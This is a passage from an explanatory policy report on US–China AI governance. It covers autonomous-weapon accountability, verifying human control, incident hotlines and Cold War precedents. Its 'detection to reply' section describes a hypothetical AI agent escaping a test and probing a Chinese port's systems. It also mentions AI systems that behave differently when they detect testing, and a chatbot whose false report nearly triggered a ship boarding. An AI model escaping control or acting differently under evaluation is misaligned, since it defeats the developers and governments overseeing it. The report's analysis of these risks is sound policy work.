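The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller question Sparrow's starting point. They argue that people accept that a well-built bridge may occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame, so they might also accept a weapon that causes fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers do. This is a serious objection, although the people who accept a bridge's risk usually benefit from the bridge, while those put at risk by a weapon may not benefit from it. Others have suggested that an officer could formally accept responsibility in advance. The public would then have someone to punish, but the officer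 would not be guilty of the harm just because they had agreed to take the blame.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes that states pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons, even when no crime is proven. This would help survivors most, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for each death. His 2007 argument was about machines that did not yet exist. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with him, says in its introduction that AI increasingly directs weapons with little human oversight.

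### Will the nearest person take the blame?

Because of this gap, institutions may also be tempted to blame whoever was closest to the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. After Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, the safety driver pleaded guilty, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company.

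An army could do the same to a lieutenant who had ten seconds to approve each target. Its logs would show exactly when she pressed the button, but not whether she had a real choice or who decided that ten seconds was enough. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, warns against confusing this kind of traceability with accountability.

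The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks the debate has become too technical. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), she traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. She argues that being responsible means answering to other people, which requires seeing the people force will affect as humans rather than data points. In her view, militaries focus instead on whether a system complies with the law, although lawful acts are not always ethical, and the phrase "responsible AI" can empty ethics of its meaning. She would rather ask whether today's choices are leading to a more violent future.

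Negotiators could not easily put her question into a treaty, and legal compliance still protects many civilians. But she identifies a danger in any scheme based on payment. A rich state could compensate every family on time, treat the cost as part of its military budget and continue as before.

### What could two governments promise each other?

The United States and China could settle three points in a short joint text without deciding who is morally to blame. As of early December 2026, neither government is known to have accepted any of these points in full.

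| Promise | What states have already accepted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not to plead that the machine acted on its own | In 2019, the parties to the Geneva weapons convention agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines | A binding text that rules out this defence and covers more than weapons |
| To investigate and report | The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of the worst war crimes; the UN's voluntary norms cover cyber acts | A duty to investigate AI accidents and share the findings |
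| To compensate | States must repair the harm from their wrongful acts | A promise to pay for harm from AI when nobody has proved a wrong |

The first promise should be the easiest, because the United States, China and Russia all accepted the 2019 principle. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a French journal on humanitarian work, also finds that the UN's work on these weapons reaffirms state responsibility. To be useful, the promise would have to cover breach as well as attribution. Otherwise a state could admit the weapon was its own but deny a breach on the grounds that nobody had meant to hit the school bus.

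The second promise would require the governments to decide who receives the report. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that a state can keep all the records that international law might require and show none of them to its own legislature or public. Armies will not give a rival a weapon's full logs, but they could report what happened, whether an AI system chose the target and what they have changed since.

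Compensation is the most difficult part, because a government that pays may seem to be admitting guilt. The International Law Commission has begun separate work on compensation for wrongful acts, which Oyarzábal welcomed in July in *Statement on the First Report on Compensation for the Damage Caused* (2026). The United States and China already have a precedent. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers misidentified the building using outdated maps. The United States paid $4.5 million to the bereaved families and the injured, calling this voluntary, and later $28 million for the building. China took the money, though it never accepted the American explanation of the mistake, and paid $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings.

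## Can promises between rivals be checked, and do they last?

A promise to keep people in control of AI is one of the hardest to check, because the evidence is in software and in an operator's head. The United States and China can still warn each other when a system fails, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for this, but they have published almost none of its rules. Earlier promises between rivals held best when each side could see a breach and had its own reasons to avoid one.

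### Why is human control so hard to verify?

Arms inspectors traditionally count physical objects. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year and compare what it found with the other's declarations. Each could also use satellites to watch for new missile silos, which take months to build. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) casts doubt on whether governments can rebuild the same kind of arms control among three nuclear rivals.

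Rivals cannot check each other's promises of human control by counting weapons, because the setting that makes an attack drone wait for an officer's approval is invisible from outside, and a single software update could change it across a whole fleet.

Random inspections would help only if the settings stayed the same until inspectors arrived. If a country had 2,000 drones and had secretly switched off the approval step in 100 of them, inspectors who examined 30 at random would have a 79% chance of finding at least one. But if its technicians could switch the step back on before the inspectors arrived, the chance would be close to zero.

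Inspectors could also record a hash of the drone's software, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different string. A matching hash would show that the drone carried the approved version at the time of inspection, but the software could be changed afterward.

The officer's log, like the housing official's, does not show whether she thought before approving, and even perfect knowledge of the software would not reveal this. The two governments would also have to agree on what to look for. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang calls for more research on actual military systems to establish what "meaningful human control" looks like in practice.

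Promises about nuclear command are even harder to check, because states hide it from each other more carefully than almost anything else. The Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* describes an interview in which the political scientist Sheena Greitens asked whether promises to keep humans in nuclear decisions might be only tactical, because any use of AI there is "really hard to verify".

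Some breaches are easier to prove than compliance. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a light, so if a ship fires a twentieth of a second after its radar detects something, nobody decided on that shot. If four officers approve 900 targets in an hour, they spend an average of 16 seconds on each. A rival with good sensors might notice such patterns, but it could not tell whether a slower response came from a person or a machine.

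### What evidence could a government offer?

| Evidence | What it would show | What it would leave open | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What the government orders its commanders to do | Whether they obey | Little, since the government chooses what to publish |
| Decision logs | Who approved each action, and how quickly | Whether that person understood the choice, and whether the log is complete | Targets, tactics and the range of sensors |
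| Demonstrations | That the system can wait for a person and can stop | How soldiers set it the next day | The system's performance and weaknesses |
| Inspections | The software and settings of some machines on one day | Later updates and machines elsewhere | Code, communications and the layout of bases |
| Exchanges of test methods | How carefully a developer looks for failures | Whether it fixed the ones it found | Which dangers worry it most, and sometimes how to evade its tests |

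Publishing doctrine is the easiest step. The United States has published its directive on autonomous weapons, so other governments can at least hold it to the text. China has published much less about how its commanders may use such weapons.

Hashes could make logs less dangerous to share. Each military could send the other a hash of every hour's log, which would reveal nothing about the log's contents. After an incident, the military could hand over the log for that hour alone, and its rival could recalculate the hash to check that nobody had altered an entry since the hash was sent. An officer could still have written a false entry originally, and a government could refuse to hand over the log. But it could not rewrite the log undetected after learning what the other side knew. Nothing in the public record suggests that Washington or Beijing has offered this.

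Exchanging test methods has the most support among experts, partly because it does not involve weapons. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests comparing how each side evaluates the risk of losing control, and how it tests systems that may behave differently when they detect a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public. Such exchanges could reassure each government that the other's engineers are competent, but would not help it check whether the other's army keeps a promise.

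### What is the incident channel for?

The channel is meant to stop one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, that governments may increasingly see system failures as signs of hostile intent. Bessent, quoted by Lonergan, said the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency". EconoTimes reports that in November he described a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. A government that only suspects a failure in the other's system might need a different route.

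Nobody has said publicly who will answer the line. Bessent leads for the American side, but China had not clearly named anyone to run it by late September, according to Wang Zhiyuan (2026) in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. Wang adds that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and that China does not want one side to set that threshold alone. In mid-November, EconoTimes still found no public answer on staffing, the threshold or what should happen after an alert.

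China and the US also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This second line may overlap with the AI safety channel, so officials will need to know which one to use if a military AI system malfunctions.

Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren propose a fuller design in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They recommend a standing body that would define incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for alerts and review each incident afterwards. Their model is the US–China maritime consultation agreement of 1998, under which naval officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks survive when the meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. The maritime meetings have a mixed record, since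 China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

In the spring of 2026, an AI chatbot's false report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, according to a CNN report retold by Wang. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used the chatbot to examine information about the ship during the war with Iran, and it reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board. Then a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless, and commanders called off the operation. CNN had four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of the matter. Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology industry worries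 about imaginary disasters and ignored this one.

The new channel would probably not have prevented the mistake. Nobody in Washington had reason to send an alert until the senior analyst spotted the error, and by then the danger had passed. The channel would have mattered if the troops had already boarded, because American officials could have explained at once what had misled them. The analyst averted the danger because they knew enough to doubt the machine and had enough authority for others to listen.

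### From detection to reply

In the earlier example, an AI agent escapes from a test in California and begins probing a Chinese port's computers. The times below are in Chinese time, early on a Saturday, when it is still Friday in the United States.

1. At 02:00, engineers at the port see an unknown program trying passwords on the system that runs the cranes. It could be an AI agent, a criminal or a spy. The governments have no common definition of an AI incident, so the engineers' superiors do not know whether the channel covers it.
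2. At 02:40, the company in California notices that its agent has left the test. The two countries have set no deadline for a company to tell its own government, and some companies notice much later than this one.
3. At 05:00, American officials consider whether to warn Beijing. The cranes still work. If the threshold is damage, nothing has happened yet. If it is loss of control, the incident is already serious. No agreed threshold exists.
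4. At 05:30, they decide to call. They have no published name or office to ask for, and the duty officer who answers may not have permission to discuss the matter.
5. At 06:00, they send a message. Chinese officials want the addresses of the servers the agent is using, while the company wants to hide what its model can do. The governments have not agreed what a warning must contain, or on a code to prove that the caller is not a deepfake.
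6. At 06:10, the port's automatic defences begin disabling the servers behind the attack, one of which belongs to a hospital in Ohio. No rule asks either side to pause automatic responses while it waits for an explanation.
7. At 09:00, Beijing replies. It may accept the explanation, ask for proof or accuse Washington of an attack. The two sides have not said whether a warning counts as an admission of fault, or when the sender owes a full report.

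The sixth step worries Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), he warns that one country's defensive AI may respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country may mistake this for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. He proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents.

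The United States and the Soviet Union worked out answers to some of these questions in their nuclear diplomacy. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have exchanged written notifications between centres staffed around the clock. Washington and Beijing could copy the centres' staffing and standard forms without revealing anything about their AI models.

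The threshold for reporting is harder to set, but the two governments could use two. Each government would have to report any system that had escaped its developer's control and entered a network in the other country, whether or not it had done damage. Reporting anything else would be voluntary.

An attacker could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, since Beijing could not see inside the Californian laboratory. But a sincere warning would normally include information that helped the port stop the agent, and an attacker who provided it would lose the benefit of the attack.

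### Did the 1972 agreement make the seas safer?

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) notes that even adversaries wrote rules for dangerous new technology during earlier periods of military innovation and tension. The best-known case is the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two different Soviet ships on consecutive days. An agreement signed in Moscow in May 1972 required crews to keep clear of each other's formations and banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies also agreed to exchange information about incidents and to meet every year to review them.

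Serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the mid-1970s, according to a widely cited American count. The agreement may not explain the whole drop. It was part of a broader easing of tensions between the two countries, which signed their first limits on nuclear missiles at the same summit. Neither navy wanted to lose a ship to a collision, and admirals could have told their captains to be careful without an agreement.

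But the rules mostly survived when relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, which suggests that the thaw was not the whole explanation. Both sides still broke the rules at times. Russia took over the Soviet side of the agreement, which remains in force after more than 50 years, though American officers have complained of dangerous Russian passes near their ships.

The agreement suited its subject because a captain could see and photograph a gun turning towards his ship, and the people who signed also commanded the ships. Rivals could not check a promise about AI settings this way. A promise about commercial AI agents would face a different problem, because neither president directly runs the companies that build them.

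### Why did nobody answer the phone?

The United States and China agreed in 2008 to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries, but neither could rely on the other to answer. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and later said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

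Nobody has published a count of crises that the link has prevented, and the available evidence about behaviour is discouraging. The Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade, even though the two militaries had also agreed rules for encounters in the air in 2015. This does not prove the link was useless, because it was never meant to control pilots and the number might have been higher without it.

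Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes the silence to the Chinese hierarchy. According to AsiaOne, she argues that no one in the system wants to talk to Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take "days if not longer". Others see the silence as a deliberate signal of anger. Some Chinese strategists have also argued that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver.

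If hierarchy is the problem, leaders could authorise a technical office in advance to receive and confirm warnings without discussing blame. But no staffing plan will help during the most important crises if silence is meant as a signal. The link remained in place after the balloon dispute, and the two defence chiefs spoke again in April 2024, after their presidents had agreed to restore military contacts.

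### What happened to the 2015 promise on cyber theft?

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. The agreement still allowed ordinary espionage. The two governments also set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, with a hotline.

The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that it had tracked 262 intrusions by 72 groups it suspected were based in China. Active intrusions had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, but the decline began in 2014, more than a year before the promise.

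The decline has several other possible causes. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014 and threatened sanctions in the weeks before the summit. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who hacked for private profit. China may also have moved the work to more skilful hackers, in which case some of the decline was only in what FireEye detected. The promise probably contributed, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the threatened sanctions.

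The agreement lasted two or three years at most. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, and the next month American prosecutors charged two more suspected hackers. China denied breaking its word.

In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Lu Chuanying of Tsinghua says diplomats spent years on norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but states ended up accusing one another because they had no technical means to verify it. He thinks AI safety is more promising because it is more technical and nobody wants a system out of control. This is fair for accidents, but AI promises have the same weakness as the 2015 promise when a state breaks them deliberately.

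### Lonergan's case for modest expectations

The political scientist Erica Lonergan argues that the talks should be judged as confidence-building measures, and that people are wrong to judge them as arms control. The dialogue and the channel would not limit what either country builds or change the balance of power, and neither includes enforcement or verification. By that standard, the channel succeeds if it gives each rival a clearer picture of the other and makes accidental escalation less likely.

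According to China Daily, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong framework for now because the American and Chinese governments see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. Chris McGuire, a former American arms control expert, calls an AI deal "extremely unlikely today" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, but he thinks Washington can make one more likely.

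Lonergan also writes that Cold War measures between Washington and Moscow can shed some light on the prospects, but that the geopolitical setting and the nature of AI raise new difficulties and opportunities. One difference she notes is that China considers AI's risks to the ruling party's security alongside its risks to international security. Chinese officials might therefore regard a chatbot that spreads forbidden political material as a serious incident, but American officials would be unlikely to accept that as a reason to use the line.

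Her argument is persuasive for the incident channel but less reassuring about Bessent's military formula. A promise that neither side has defined or can check may add to the uncertainty that a confidence-building measure is supposed to reduce. An American commander who relied on the promise and saw a Chinese drone open fire would not know whether a person had ordered the attack.

### Why keep a promise that nobody can enforce?

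The simplest reason for a state to keep its promises is reciprocity. The state wants the other side to keep its promises too, but this incentive depends on how quickly the other side would discover a breach.

In an invented example, two states each gain 3 points a year while both observe a limit on autonomous weapons. A state that secretly breaks it gains 5 a year until its rival finds out, after which both abandon the limit and gain 1 a year each. Over six years, a state gains 18 points if both comply, 10 if it cheats and is found out after one year, and 22 if it cheats and stays hidden for four. Cheating therefore gains a state more than complying if it can stay secret for more than three years, which is quite possible with a software setting.

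Reputation gives a government another reason to keep its promises, particularly if it wants other countries to accept its leadership on AI. It matters less when a breach is secret, and large powers often survive public ones. Domestic law may be a stronger constraint. Congress has written human control of nuclear launches into American policy, so a president cannot drop the principle simply by ignoring what Biden said in Lima. China has no independent legislature or courts to constrain its leader in this way, though an order from Xi could bind Chinese officers just as firmly while he remains in charge.

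The best reason for a state to keep such a promise is its own safety. A general who fears that early-warning software will mistake sunlight for missiles has reason to keep a person in charge whatever the enemy does, even without inspections. This makes the nuclear promise more believable than promises about drones, where jamming gives each army a strong reason to let the machine decide. AsiaOne reports Bessent's assurance that competition over AI would not affect the two countries' understanding on military use. That seems plausible in peacetime, but it would be much harder to believe during a war or if either side had evidence that the other was cheating.

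### What have unofficial talks produced?

By June 2026 the participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had met for 14 rounds and published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues.

Brookings describes in unusual detail how they worked. At first they published nothing. Each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail, so that neither could claim the other knew too little about the dangers to bother with safeguards. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed war games in which one country had an accident and players could not tell whether it was China or the United States. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams.

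The strongest claim that the dialogue influenced governments concerns nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation to the dialogue and had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, said that the participants agreed on keeping humans in control of launch decisions and that Biden and Xi then endorsed this principle in Lima. The events did happen in that order, and Kahl knew the officials involved. But Washington had made a broader pledge with Britain and France in 2022, so the dialogue can hardly have given the Americans the idea. It may have done more to show Chinese officials that they could accept the principle.

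The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) records a consensus that the two countries should agree not to "conduct cyber-attacks on the other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure". The participants also asked for talks on compatible testing methods and a separate dialogue on loss of control, involving leading laboratories. They called official contacts on the digital economy "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained".

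A year later, Bessent's agenda for the new dialogue included sharing test methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This matches the recommendation, but officials could have got the same idea from their own staff or companies. Neither government has publicly accepted the ban on attacking data centres.

The newest proposals come from the Brookings–Tsinghua group. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants the two countries to ban autonomous attacks on nuclear command, protect energy, finance and healthcare, and agree on a definition of human control. They published these ideas about two weeks before Xi's state visit in September. The two governments then agreed on an incident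 channel, but Bessent had already announced plans for a safety protocol in May. AsiaOne found that neither government had publicly endorsed the experts' proposals.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. In Xiao and colleagues, he suggests that the two governments divide nuclear operations into steps, assess the risk of each and decide which must exclude AI. He also suggests that they encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle agreed in Lima. Britain and France have already made similar pledges, but Russia has not.
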